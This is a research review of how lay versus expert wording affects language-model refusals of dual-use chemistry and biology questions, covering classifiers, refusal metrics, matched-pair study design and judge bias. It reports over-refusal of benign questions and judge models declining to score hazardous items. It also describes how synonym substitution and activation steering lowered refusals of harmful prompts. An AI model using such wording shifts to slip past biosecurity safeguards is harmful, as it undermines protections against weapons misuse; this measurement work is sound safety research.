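# Expert terminology and lay wording in dual-use chemistry and biology requests to language models

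## How models refuse science questions, and why wording might matter

The companies behind the best-known large language models, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), try to keep them from helping anyone build a chemical or biological weapon. Most chemistry and biology questions have nothing to do with weapons, but some come close enough that a model may refuse to answer, and the wording can affect whether it does. A biochemist and a schoolteacher who want the same fact will often ask for it in different words, so one may get an answer and the other a refusal, even though the fact is no more dangerous in one case than in the other.

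In linguistics, a register is the variety of language a person uses in a particular setting. Two registers matter for this subject. Lay wording puts a request in everyday words, with common names and no technical abbreviations. Expert wording puts the same request in the vocabulary a trained chemist or biologist would naturally use.

### Dual-use knowledge

Knowledge is dual-use when it serves legitimate research or medicine but could also help someone who means harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating the components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash, so for a time, research on the medicine was also research on the poison. Live vaccines are a clearer case, because their makers have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against.

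The text of a dual-use question rarely shows which use the person intends. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) argues that the harm in such cases depends on who is asking and why, and that a system that reads only the request has to guess. Asking people for their reasons does not help much, because anyone can give a false one.

Researchers who test models need a more precise definition of dual-use than that, and their definitions differ. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, had 15 specialists write 542 questions by hand for a test called BioTIER. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* classes 149 of them as dual-use, meaning that a model should refuse to answer them for the general public but answer them for researchers with verified credentials. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) applies a mechanical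 rule to its 141 prompts on protein design. A protein counts as dual-use if its source organism is on the US government's list of select agents or requires the highest level of laboratory containment, or if a protein database marks it as a toxin. The prompts vary the protein, keep the task the same and all use specialist language, so they test how models react to the subject but not how they react to the wording.

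### Three places where a request can stop

Some refusals come from a model's training, during which developers reward it for declining certain requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's earlier method, which trained models to judge the intent behind a request and then either comply fully or refuse outright. The paper illustrates the method's weakness with two requests for the same technical information. OpenAI's model o3 answered the one that read like an engineering calculation and refused the one that read like a request for instructions. The requests differ in the purpose they suggest as well as in their vocabulary, so this single pair doesn't show which difference o3 reacted to.

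OpenAI's replacement, safe-completion training, grades the answer instead. Each answer to a safety-related request gets a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose a detailed answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, which gives it a reward of 0.2. A general answer that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets a reward of 0.6, so training pushes the model towards the general answer. A curt refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it gets little reward. In principle, this should make wording matter less, because the same answer is equally safe however the person phrased the question. But the model still has to read the request before choosing its answer, and under OpenAI's policy it should still disengage when a user states a clear intent to do harm. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a test built on matched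 versions of the same task, found that minor paraphrases can change models' behaviour.

A **safety classifier** is a separate model that screens requests or answers and can block them. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic described its classifiers as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and keep the main model from responding. Anthropic trains them from a written set of rules about what is in and out of scope, and leaves a safety margin in which the classifier blocks material that is very likely harmless. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes similar monitors that run across OpenAI's products and block responses that look unsafe. A classifier can block a request that the main model would have answered. Because it has learned from its own set of examples, the words that trigger it may differ from those that make the main model refuse.

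In a **fallback to a weaker model**, a classifier still detects the request, but a less capable model answers it. Blocked requests to Fable 5 originally went to Claude Opus 4.8 and later to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* states that in Fable 5's successor, queries about life-science research still go to the Opus models. In an older design, described in Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, the filter stopped the message with an error, and the user could then switch to an earlier model by hand. A fallback probably matters more to a specialist with a hard research problem, who may need the capabilities the weaker model lacks, than to someone with a schoolbook question, who may not notice the difference.

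Outside testers often see only the final result and have to infer where the request stopped. Weidener and colleagues count a reply blocked by a content filter as a direct refusal. They found that 99.8% of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, which they take as a sign that the refusals came from a few stock templates on the access path rather than from the model reasoning about each case. In a smaller test on 36 of their prompts, they varied the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's question. The refusal rates of Anthropic's models moved by at most 6.7 percentage points, against 26.7 to 86.7 points for other companies' models, which fits that reading. Although this test varied the standing instruction and not the question, it suggests that phrasing could matter a great deal at one of the three places where a request can stop and hardly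 at all at another.

The layers also change without notice. Over three months, SecureBio recorded a rise of almost 30% in refusals by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the BioTIER questions that a model should decline, and traced it to new blocks in the programming interface. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* notes that the best systems on that test, which decline more than 90% of the high-risk questions, combine trained refusal with system-level blocking. Any measured effect of wording therefore applies to one system at one date.

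### Refusals, partial answers and uplift

A refusal is a response that withholds the substance of what the person asked for. Studies count refusals in several ways. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, count only explicit refusals, in which a sentence of the response states that the model cannot, will not or may not do what the user asked. This test is easy to apply consistently, but it misses responses that politely evade the request without saying so.

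Instead of answering fully or refusing, a model can give a partial answer, which includes some of the substance and withholds the rest. Developers often want this for dual-use requests. OpenAI trains its models to give the general public high-level insight into dual-use biology but leave out the detailed steps. It keeps to this approach in its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, which reports on safe completion alongside unnecessary refusals.

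How a study treats partial answers can change its headline figure by half. Weidener and colleagues sort responses from 19 models into five classes:

| Class of response | Share of all responses |
|---|---|
| Full compliance | 52.8% |
| Partial compliance, with substantive parts missing | 15.8% |
| Indirect refusal, which deflects or answers a narrower question | 1.1% |
| Direct refusal | 29.1% |
| Non-responsive (off-topic, cut short or empty) | 1.3% |

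The paper defines strict refusal in its results section as direct plus indirect refusal, which gives 30.2%, but in its methods section as direct refusal plus non-response, which would give 30.4%. The inconsistency makes little difference here, but counting everything short of full compliance gives 47.3%. That broader count matters when comparing expert and lay wording, because if experts tend to get full answers and lay users partial ones, a study that counts only outright refusals will miss the difference.

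Over-refusal, which people who build classifiers call a false positive, is the refusal of a request that deserved an answer. Wybitul pairs it with under-refusal, in which the system answers a request it should have declined. SecureBio found that over-refusal was uncommon on the harmless questions in BioTIER. Even the most reluctant of the 52 models answered 75% of them, and the questions that cautious models wrongly refused were mostly close to dangerous subjects. Whether refusing a dual-use question counts as over-refusal depends on who is asking. The refusal is correct for an anonymous member of the public but an over-refusal for a verified virologist, and the wording of the question does not prove which of them is asking.

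Uplift is how much more successful a person is at a task with a model than without it, when they can also use other resources. For malicious users, Anthropic defines it as help towards serious harm that they could not have had from other sources such as search engines. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and others examined whether models let novices do better than they would with the internet alone, in a February 2026 research paper quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. A model's knowledge sets an upper limit on its uplift. If the model refuses, the person gets less than that limit, and possibly nothing.

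### What expert wording looks like

Expert wording takes several forms, and a single request can combine them.

| Form | Lay wording | Expert wording |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic name | aspirin | 2-acetoxybenzoic acid |
| Systematic name | nail-polish remover (acetone) | propan-2-one |
| Abbreviation | copy a piece of DNA | PCR amplification |
| Organism name | baker's yeast | *Saccharomyces cerevisiae* |
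| Protocol language | spin the tube until the cells collect at the bottom | pellet the cells by centrifugation |

A systematic name is a chemical name derived from a compound's structure by the rules of IUPAC, the international chemistry union. The name 2-acetoxybenzoic acid, for example, describes a benzene ring with an acid group attached and an acetoxy group on the neighbouring carbon atom. A chemist could draw the compound from this name alone, but a pharmacy customer would not know that it means aspirin. Working chemists mostly say "aspirin" too, so an experiment that uses systematic names throughout tests wording that experts understand but rarely use.

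Abbreviations tend to narrow the meaning of a request. PCR, the polymerase chain reaction, is one way of copying DNA, using repeated heating and cooling, while a lay person who asks how to copy DNA has not chosen a method. Scientific names of organisms usually change the meaning less, although they can distinguish species that share a common name. Protocol language, the wording of laboratory instructions, uses verbs such as "pellet", "elute" and "anneal", and often includes quantities and temperatures. An expert request that includes quantities is more specific than the lay version, so a difference in refusals may have nothing to do with vocabulary.

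### The keyword argument

The suspicion that wording decides who gets an answer rests on four premises, which together make up the keyword argument:

1. Systems refuse partly because of particular words.
2. Lay wording of a dual-use request contains more of those words than expert wording does.
3. So systems refuse lay requesters more often than experts who want the same thing.
4. Novices have the most to gain from a model, so the difference distorts estimates of uplift.

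Trigger words, the kind described in premise 1, raise the chance of refusal whatever the request means. As direct evidence of this effect, Zhang and colleagues report that adding one word associated with harm but unrelated to the request raised the refusal rate by as much as 49 percentage points.

Premise 2 is an intuitively appealing claim about vocabulary. Everyday names for dangerous things appear in news reports and crime stories, while systematic names appear mainly in journals and catalogues, so a model might well learn to associate the common name with alarm and the technical one with routine work. The wording gap measures the size of this effect. It is the refusal rate on lay wording minus the refusal rate on expert wording of the same requests, and the keyword argument can hold only if it is positive. If a system refuses 30 of 100 requests in lay wording and 10 of the same 100 in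 expert wording, the gap is +20 percentage points.

A rival hypothesis to premise 2 is that the gap is negative because technical terms themselves trigger refusals. Few people outside a laboratory write about receptor binding or viral vectors, and a classifier built to catch weapons research could learn to treat such language as a warning sign. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found refusals on five of eight medical benchmarks, at rates from 8.0% to 99.4%. On two of them, the refusals clustered in basic-science questions, such as those on how drugs act on receptors. OpenAI also acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. Neither observation separates the effect of vocabulary from that of subject matter, since a question about receptors is technical in both.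 Premise 2 and its rival could also both hold, with premise 2 describing a model's trained refusals and the rival describing the classifier that screens its input.

Premise 3 follows from the first two only if nothing else about the requests has the opposite effect. For instance, a lay question may be vaguer, which makes it easier to answer safely.

Premise 4 concerns novices, the main focus of the safeguards. OpenAI says it withholds detail on dual-use biology to prevent misuse by novices, and its threshold for "High" biological capability is meaningful assistance to novices with basic relevant training. If premise 3 is true, uplift estimates could be too low or too high. When novices in a trial ask in lay wording, the system will refuse many of their requests, and the trial will understate what they could obtain after learning the vocabulary. When specialists write the test questions, the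 system will answer more of them than it would for a real beginner, and the estimate will be too high.

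## When a lay question and an expert question are the same request

Measuring the wording gap requires pairs of lay and expert questions that ask for the same thing. Such pairs are hard to write because putting a question into technical language tends to change what it asks for.

### What has to stay the same

Two people are making the same request if they want the same information about the same substance or organism, at the same level of detail. One way to check is to consider whether a single answer, reworded for each person, would satisfy both.

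Old aspirin tablets smell of vinegar because aspirin reacts with moisture and releases acetic acid, the acid in vinegar. A person could ask about this in at least four ways:

| | General question | Detailed question |
|---|---|---|
| Lay wording | Why does old aspirin smell of vinegar? | How much of the aspirin in a tablet breaks down in a year at 30 °C and 75% humidity? |
| Expert wording | Why does aged acetylsalicylic acid smell of acetic acid? | What fraction of acetylsalicylic acid hydrolyses over 12 months at 30 °C and 75% relative humidity? |

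Each column is a matched pair, but someone who tries to make the first lay question sound expert will often write the detailed expert question instead, because specialists tend to ask specific things. That version is about a quantity instead of a cause, and it adds a time, a temperature and a humidity. With a dangerous substance, a request for quantities under stated conditions is riskier, and a model could be right to treat it differently.

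Rewording a lay question in expert terms can also change which substance or organism it refers to. *Rhizopus stolonifer* is only one of several species called "bread mould". "Alcohol" could mean the ethanol in a drink or the isopropyl alcohol in a first-aid kit, and whoever rewords the question has to pick one.

A stated purpose is also part of a request's content, so the lay and expert versions should either both include it or both leave it out. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) reports a 17-point gap between formal and colloquial Bengali in how often harmful requests succeeded, but the two versions also differ in who seems to be asking and why, so the gap cannot be attributed to register alone.

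One difference remains even in a well-matched pair, because the expert version suggests that its author has some training. The comparison is still valid, since this impression comes from the wording itself and is therefore part of the effect that the wording gap measures.

### Checking the pairs

Someone other than the writer should check whether a lay question and an expert question ask for the same thing, because the writer is badly placed to judge. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026), five annotators read several ways of telling a model to write an exact number of words. All five agreed that two of the wordings demanded exactly that number, yet models complied 12.2 percentage points less often with one than with the other. So wording can change a model's behaviour even when people agree on the meaning, at least for a harmless instruction about length. Checking chemistry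 or biology pairs would take someone fluent in both lay and expert language, since a lay annotator can't tell whether a technical term has narrowed the question.

Language models are cheaper checkers, but they can fail on chemical and biological requests. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, split harmful requests into an instruction and the content it concerned, translated one or both parts into Chinese or Spanish, and had a language model decide whether each version kept the original intent. The checker rejected 24 unaltered copyright requests. Of the 17 chemical and biological requests that reached the check, 14 dropped out, with 105 missing verdicts between them, leaving only three to analyse. The checker had returned empty replies, possibly because it was declining to handle the subject. Across the whole set, the missing verdicts also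 varied between versions of the same request by more than chance would explain. A study of expert wording that relied on such a check could lose most of its hazardous pairs, and the remaining pairs might not be typical.

### A design that isolates wording

The design then includes matched pairs on benign, dual-use and hazardous subjects, so each risk level appears in both registers. Without the benign pairs, researchers couldn't tell whether a system that refuses fewer expert requests is worse at spotting danger or just less inclined to refuse. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing whether models treat groups of people fairly, similarly calls for 40% to 50% of its question templates to be written as matched pairs in two registers. Researchers can then separate the effect of register from the effect of the group and see whether one changes the other.

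A comparison of registers needs several phrasings of each, because a result might depend on the wording of a single sentence. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested whether telling a model that a lawyer was asking raised its refusals, then repeated part of the test with paraphrases of similar length and style. The direction of the effect stayed the same, but its size sometimes changed. Apertus refused 34 times with one version of the lawyer's introduction and 57 times when only the wording of that introduction changed. A difference of that size between two paraphrases in the same style could easily be mistaken for a difference between registers.

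Each prompt also needs several sampled responses, because language models choose their words partly at random. Even with that randomness switched off, small numerical differences can change a response. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, ran the same saved models twice under the same recorded settings, with one response per prompt. One model gave unsafe responses 3.0 percentage points more often than the baseline in the first run and 5.5 points less often in the second. They then switched to eight responses per prompt for their main comparison.

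More samples remove only part of the noise. Suppose a model refuses a given prompt with probability *p*, which differs from prompt to prompt, and researchers take *K* samples of each. Applied to refusals, the formula that Latif and colleagues give for the variance of the observed refusal rate from one prompt to the next is

variance = Var(*p*) + average of *p*(1 − *p*) / *K*

The second term is sampling noise. For a prompt that the model refuses half the time, it falls from 0.25 with one sample to about 0.03 with eight. The first term reflects real differences between prompts and does not change with the number of samples. Pairing removes much of it, because comparing the two versions of a question cancels whatever makes the model likely to refuse both.

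### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. A model receives 200 benign questions, each in a lay and an expert version, and gives one response to each version:

| | Refuses expert version | Answers expert version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses lay version | 11 | 25 |
| Answers lay version | 9 | 155 |

The model refuses 36 lay versions (18%) and 20 expert versions (10%), so the wording gap is +8 percentage points.

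The 11 pairs that it refuses in both versions count towards both rates, so they cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other. The 155 pairs that it answers in both versions never enter either count of refusals. That leaves the discordant pairs, in which the model refuses one version and answers the other. If *b* is the number refused only in lay wording, *c* the number refused only in expert wording and *n* the total number of pairs, then

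gap = (*b* − *c*) / *n* = (25 − 9) / 200 = 0.08

The standard error, which measures how much this gap would vary from one sample of questions to another, also depends only on *b*, *c* and *n*:

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* = √(34 − 1.28) / 200 ≈ 0.0286

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, from about 2.4 to 13.6 points. The gap is probably positive, but its size is quite uncertain.

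Suppose the model refused both versions of 80 pairs instead of 11, and the discordant pairs stayed the same. The refusal rates would rise to 52.5% and 44.5%, but the gap and its interval would not change. An analysis that treated the lay and expert questions as two unrelated samples would give an interval from about −1.8 to 17.8 points, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that wording had no detectable effect.

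*Qistas* and Latif and colleagues both compare paired yes-or-no outcomes with McNemar's exact test, which follows the same logic. If wording made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to fall on either side. With 34 discordant pairs, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 9 would then occur about 0.9% of the time.

When each version is sampled several times, the researcher can calculate the difference in refusal rate between the two versions in each pair and average those differences, since a pair no longer has a simple yes-or-no outcome. The unit of analysis is still the pair, because counting eight responses to one question as eight independent questions would make the confidence interval too narrow.

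### Youden's J

A wording gap shows that a system refuses one register more often, but not whether it tells dangerous requests from harmless ones better in that register. Youden's J measures this. *The Dutch Draw* (2022) traces the index to a 1950 paper by Youden on diagnostic tests and defines it as the true-positive rate plus the true-negative rate, minus 1. For refusals, this simplifies to

*J* = refusal rate on hazardous requests − refusal rate on benign requests

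The score is 1 for a system that refuses every hazardous request and no benign one, and 0 for a system that refuses everything or refuses at random, whatever the mix of requests in the test. It is negative if the system refuses benign requests more often than hazardous ones. Some studies treat a different class of requests as the dangerous one, as Weidener and colleagues do with dual-use prompts.

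Calculating J separately for each register shows what a wording gap means in practice. Suppose the benign refusal rates are those of the worked example, 18% and 10%, and consider three invented results on hazardous requests:

| Refusals of hazardous requests, lay / expert | Wording gap on hazardous requests | J, lay | J, expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 82% | +8 points | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 90% / 90% | 0 points | 0.72 | 0.80 |
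| 90% / 60% | +30 points | 0.72 | 0.50 |

In the first case, the system is less likely to refuse any request in expert wording, but it separates dangerous from harmless requests equally well in both wordings. In the second case, the system is equally strict about hazardous requests in both wordings, and only lay users with harmless questions are worse off. The third case is a security problem because the system misses far more hazardous requests in expert wording. All three systems have the same 8-point gap on benign questions, so testing only benign pairs would not distinguish them.

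### How the choice of test questions changes the result

A small study by DeLeeuw (2026), in *BioRefusalAudit*, shows how easily a difference between sets of questions can look like an effect of wording. DeLeeuw, an independent researcher, built the project over a hackathon weekend. One part compares how Gemma 2 2B-IT, a small open model from Google, responds to prompts phrased as labels for a category of subject and to prompts phrased as explicit requests:

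| Risk level and phrasing | Prompts | Answers | Hedges | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, category label | 23 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Benign, explicit request | 100 | 84% | 0% | 16% |
| Hazard-adjacent, category label | 22 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Hazard-adjacent, explicit request | 100 | 33% | 0% | 67% |

A hedge here is a noncommittal response that still partly addresses the subject. On hazard-adjacent biology, the model went from hedging every time to refusing two-thirds of the time.

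The small sample doesn't explain the jump in refusals from 0% to 67%. A model with a true refusal rate of 13% would still produce no refusals on 22 prompts about one time in twenty, but one with a rate near 67% almost never would. However, a separate language model generated the explicit requests, and they are not rewordings of the category labels, so the jump could reflect differences in content as much as in wording. Refusals of benign biology prompts also rose, from 0% to 16%, which suggests that part of the change was unrelated to hazard.

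How hedges are scored matters as much as which prompts are used. If only refusals count, J is 0 for the category labels and 0.51 for the explicit requests, so the model seems to recognise danger only when a request is explicit. If hedges also count as refusals, J for the category labels rises to 0.70, higher than for the explicit requests. In DeLeeuw's first scoring run, a software bug wrongly labelled 29 of 75 responses as refusals, which he corrected by rescoring the stored text.

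A limit on response length can also distort comparisons between wordings. When DeLeeuw capped responses at 80 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), neither of the two Gemma models he tested refused anything. In an early run by Zhou and colleagues with a cap of 1,024 tokens, 10% of one model's responses were cut off, and that share differed by up to 6.8 percentage points between versions of the request. Expert questions may well get longer answers than lay ones, so a tight cap could by itself create a difference in results between the two wordings.

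### How the choice of judge changes the result

In most studies, another language model acts as the judge, reading each response and classifying it. The judge can change the result more than the wording does. SORRY-Bench is a test of 440 unsafe requests, with reworded versions of each, and it comes with its own judge. Latif and colleagues scored several models on its original requests with that judge and with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5:

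| Model | Rate under SORRY-Bench's judge | Rate under Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model | 13.1% | 5.7% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 looks five times as compliant under one judge as under the other. The small open model has the lowest compliance rate of the three models under SORRY-Bench's judge and the highest under Haiku. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) collects similar reversals from earlier work on attacks against models.

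The two judges apply different rules. SORRY-Bench's judge produces a fulfilment rate, the share of unsafe requests that a model answers in substance, while Haiku labels each answer safe or unsafe. An answer that complies in a harmless way could therefore count as fulfilment for SORRY-Bench but as safe for Haiku. A smaller part of the difference between their results comes from how the audit counted missing answers. GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 54 of the 440 requests, and OpenAI's systems blocked another 37. The audit recorded all 91 as safe, but leaving them out raises the Haiku figure only from 3.4% to 4.3%.

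In a study of wording, a safe-or-unsafe label is the wrong measure for benign questions, because a needless refusal also counts as safe. The judge has to decide whether the response gives the person the substance of what they asked for, regardless of vocabulary, which is difficult when answers to expert questions are full of technical terms. *SARSteer* (2025) compared a model judge with human annotators on 500 responses from systems that take spoken input. The judge labeled 43 responses unsafe that the humans considered safe, and only three safe that they considered unsafe. It tended to mislabel safe responses because they contained words connected with a dangerous topic.

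If a judge's errors are equally common in both registers, the measured difference between two rates equals the true difference multiplied by the judge's J, according to *Balanced Accuracy* (2025). A judge that recognises 90% of refusals and mistakes 10% of answers for refusals has a J of 0.8, so it would reduce the 8-point gap in the worked example to 6.4 points. This is one reason to trust a paired difference more than the two rates it is calculated from. When Zhou and colleagues compared translating one part of a request with translating the other, the largest difference was 13.7 points under one judge and 12.1 under another.

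If the judge's error rates differ between registers, the measured gap can even change sign. Suppose the judge still recognises 90% of refusals but mistakes 5% of lay answers and 15% of expert answers for refusals. The measured refusal rates would then be 20.3% for lay wording and 22.5% for expert wording, turning a true gap of +8 points into −2.2. A study could guard against this by having people score a sample from each register and comparing the judge's error rates between the two.

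Adding more model judges is a weaker safeguard. In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), seven judges scored the same responses, and their agreement was only 0.232, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that even close agreement did not reliably mean the judges were right, since they may all miss the same things.

In chemistry and biology, the judge may also refuse to give a verdict. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked Anthropic's models to screen protein sequences, and Claude Opus 4.8 declined to engage with 368 of 482 toxin-related sequences but only 24 of 362 harmless ones. In a side comparison of judges, Latif and colleagues found that a version of Claude sometimes declined to score material related to chemical and biological weapons, and they left those items out. Discarding such items removes the more hazardous part of the test. If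 the judge declines more often when an answer contains technical terms, more verdicts will also be missing from one register than the other, so a study needs to report how many are missing from each.

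## Whether particular words set off refusals

The keyword argument's first premise is that systems refuse partly because of particular words. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) provided the earliest systematic evidence for this, using 250 safe questions with words that usually appear in dangerous ones, such as where to buy a can of "coke". Llama 2, Meta's open model at the time, refused 38% of these questions outright and another 21.6% in part. OpenAI's GPT-4 refused 6.4% outright, mostly ones asking for private details about fictional characters. The researchers called the pattern "lexical overfitting" and suspected that words like "killing" had rarely appeared in a harmless sense in Llama 2's safety training, but they couldn't check because Meta had not published the data.

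For *OR-Bench* (2024), Cui, Chiang and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful requests into 80,000 safe prompts. Across 32 models, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones (rank correlation 0.89). Newer models usually refused fewer safe prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate on the roughly 1,000 hardest safe prompts fell from 57.4% to 12.7% over three releases, but the last release also refused only 62% of toxic prompts. By then, leading models could answer nearly all of XSTest's questions.

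Neither test shows that the words themselves caused the refusals. Many of OR-Bench's safe prompts are still about theft, weapons or self-harm, so a model could be reacting to the subject. To separate the effect of wording from that of subject, a test would have to change one word and keep the rest of the prompt the same.

### Adding or replacing one word

Zhang and colleagues did this with eight open models from four families, with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model answered each prompt at least ten times.

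In the first experiment, the researchers added an unrelated harm word to the end of 130 prompts that all eight models had answered at least some of the time. The prompts came from a pool of harmful requests, but the models had refused them only 3% to 22% of the time before the change. Adding the word raised refusal rates by 10 to 49 percentage points, with the smallest increase in the smallest model and the largest increase in the largest model.

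To test whether the models refused because they hadn't noticed that the word didn't belong, the researchers asked one of them, Qwen3.5-4B, in a separate conversation to name the accidentally inserted word. Even on prompts where it did so more than 90% of the time, the word raised refusals by 19 to 33 points, depending on its position.

When answering, however, the model seems to treat the word as meaningful. The researchers added ten strong trigger words to 20 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. The refusal rate was 37 points higher than with neutral words, and in 98.6% of the refusals the model addressed the added word as part of the request. The model was therefore refusing a request it had misread, which is less mechanical than matching a word against a list.

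The second experiment is closer to the difference between lay and expert wording, because the word that changes matters to the sentence's meaning. The researchers took harmless OR-Bench prompts that a model refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that had no harmful association. This lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. Replacing a word with little influence on the model's internal state changed refusals by at most 2 points.

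Some of these synonyms probably changed the request. Two language models that had not done the rewriting compared the original and edited prompts. One classified 61% of the replacements as the same request, and the other 79%. Among the pairs that both classified as the same, the replacement lowered the refusal rate by 2 to 16 points, which is a better estimate of the effect of wording alone.

The choice of synonym mattered much less than removing the original word. In a related test on harmless prompts, a randomly chosen synonym lowered the refusal rate by 4 to 24 points, and the synonym that the researchers' method ranked best lowered it by only 2 to 8 points more.

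Replacing a word also lowered refusals of harmful prompts by 8 to 23 points. The reduction was 1 to 11 points where the first judge accepted the new version as the same request. For about a quarter of the harmful prompts, the researchers found no harmless-sounding word that kept the meaning. The share of responses that a separate model rated as harmful rose by at most 4 points, so most of the prompts that were no longer refused did not get harmful answers.

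### The crossed design

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the effect inside the models. As a model processes a prompt, it computes an internal state, a long list of numbers that determines what it writes next. The researchers read this state at the last two positions before the answer begins.

They combined 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words. Each pair consisted of a harm word and a neutral word of similar length, such as "bomb" and "garden". They added each word to the end of each prompt and subtracted the state for the neutral version from the state for the harmful one. The subtraction cancels the effect of the prompt itself and of having any stray word at the end. What remains is the shift *D* that harm word *w* causes in prompt *p*, which they split into four parts:

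*D*(*p*, *w*) = *μ* + *A*(*p*) + *B*(*w*) + *I*(*p*, *w*)

Real shifts are long lists of numbers, but an invented example with single numbers shows how the split works:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Prompt 2 | 2 | 1 |

The four shifts average 3, which is the shared part, *μ*. The shifts for prompt 1 average 4.5, so its prompt part is +1.5. The shifts for word 1 average 4, so its word part is +1. Adding the three parts predicts a shift of 5.5 for word 1 in prompt 1. The actual shift is 6, and the remaining 0.5 is the interaction, which is specific to that combination.

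In Qwen3.5-4B, the four parts made up these shares of the total squared shift at the first of the two positions:

| Part | What it captures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | The push that all the harm words have in common | 30% |
| Prompt | How much a given prompt alters the push, whatever the word | 32% |
| Word | How much a given word differs from the others | 15% |
| Interaction | Effects of particular combinations | 23% |

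The shared part is twice the size of the word part, so different harm words move the model's state in much the same direction. If each word had affected the model in its own way, the word part would be large and the shared part small. The difference is smaller at the second position, where the shared part is 21% and the word part is 16%.

The large prompt part shows that context matters too. Further evidence comes from XSTest, which matches its safe questions with unsafe ones that use the same alarming word. The researchers measured how far each prompt moved a model's state along the shared direction. A randomly chosen unsafe prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen safe one 94% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the model. So the models distinguish killing a person from killing a computer process, even though the word "kill" pushes both towards refusal.

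To test whether the shared direction causes refusals or is only a by-product of them, the researchers altered the models' internal state without changing the text. They measured the direction separately in each of the eight models. Subtracting 1.5 times the average shift from prompts with an added harm word lowered refusals by 9 to 28 points, or 41% to 92% of the increase the word had caused. Adding the same amount to the original prompts, without the word, raised refusals by 4 to 39 points. Half the amount had smaller effects of the same kind, and random directions of the same size changed refusals by at most 2 points. This is strong evidence that the shift contributes to the refusals.

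### Alarming words and reassuring words

The researchers then used the direction to score 71,583 English words by how far each moved Qwen3.5-4B's state. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime scored highest. Weapon words scored lower. In the crossed design, "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade" also fitted the shared pattern least well and had the weakest effect on refusals, so the words that trigger refusals in these models are not mainly weapon terms.

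One version of the scan also gave high scores to "proteins" and "phytoplankton", although adding words like these did not change refusals. Two ordinary biology words are weak evidence about technical language as a whole, but they show that a high score needs to be checked against the model's responses.

The scores also differ from one model to another. The rank correlation between models' word lists ranged from 0.29 to 0.81, and only 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight models.

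The finding most relevant to experts is that no class of seemingly reassuring words reliably lowered refusals. Before running the scan, the researchers chose 24 such words by hand from six classes, including professional, educational and authorisation terms. The largest fall for any class was 2.9 points, which was within the range of chance, and words about containment raised refusals by 7.5 points. The scan did find words that lowered refusals, but they had nothing to do with qualifications.

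This result is evidence against the idea that experts get answers because they sound qualified. If expert wording does help, it is more likely because it leaves out the alarming everyday word. The test isn't conclusive, because adding one professional term to the end of a lay question differs greatly from writing the whole question as a chemist would.

These results also may not fully apply to the systems that most people use. All eight models are small, with openly available weights, and the prompts covered harms in general instead of chemistry and biology. No separate safety classifier screened the requests. The count of explicit refusals also included responses that went on to answer. Within those limits, premise 1 holds. Single words change refusals, but the effect is moderate when the meaning stays fixed, and the models also interpret context fairly well.

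### How training creates trigger words

Zhang and colleagues did not test where this sensitivity comes from. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, produced it deliberately by changing the training data. Safety training often uses example answers that open with a stock sentence, such as an apology and a statement that the model can't help, followed by an explanation. The researchers took 256 harmful questions containing one of five words and trained a separate model for each word. In each case, they put the stock sentence only on the answers to questions with that word, and the other answers gave just the explanation. They then asked each model 50 harmless questions per word and recorded how many it answered:

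| Word in the harmless question | No stock sentences in training | Stock sentence tied to this word | Stock sentence tied to another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
| money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| steal | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| shoot | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

Each word became a stronger trigger when the stock sentence was tied to it. The drop for "kill" is only three questions out of 50, and most of the drop for "money" also occurred when the sentence was tied to a different word. The results for "drug", "steal" and "shoot" are more convincing because the drop was largely confined to the chosen word.

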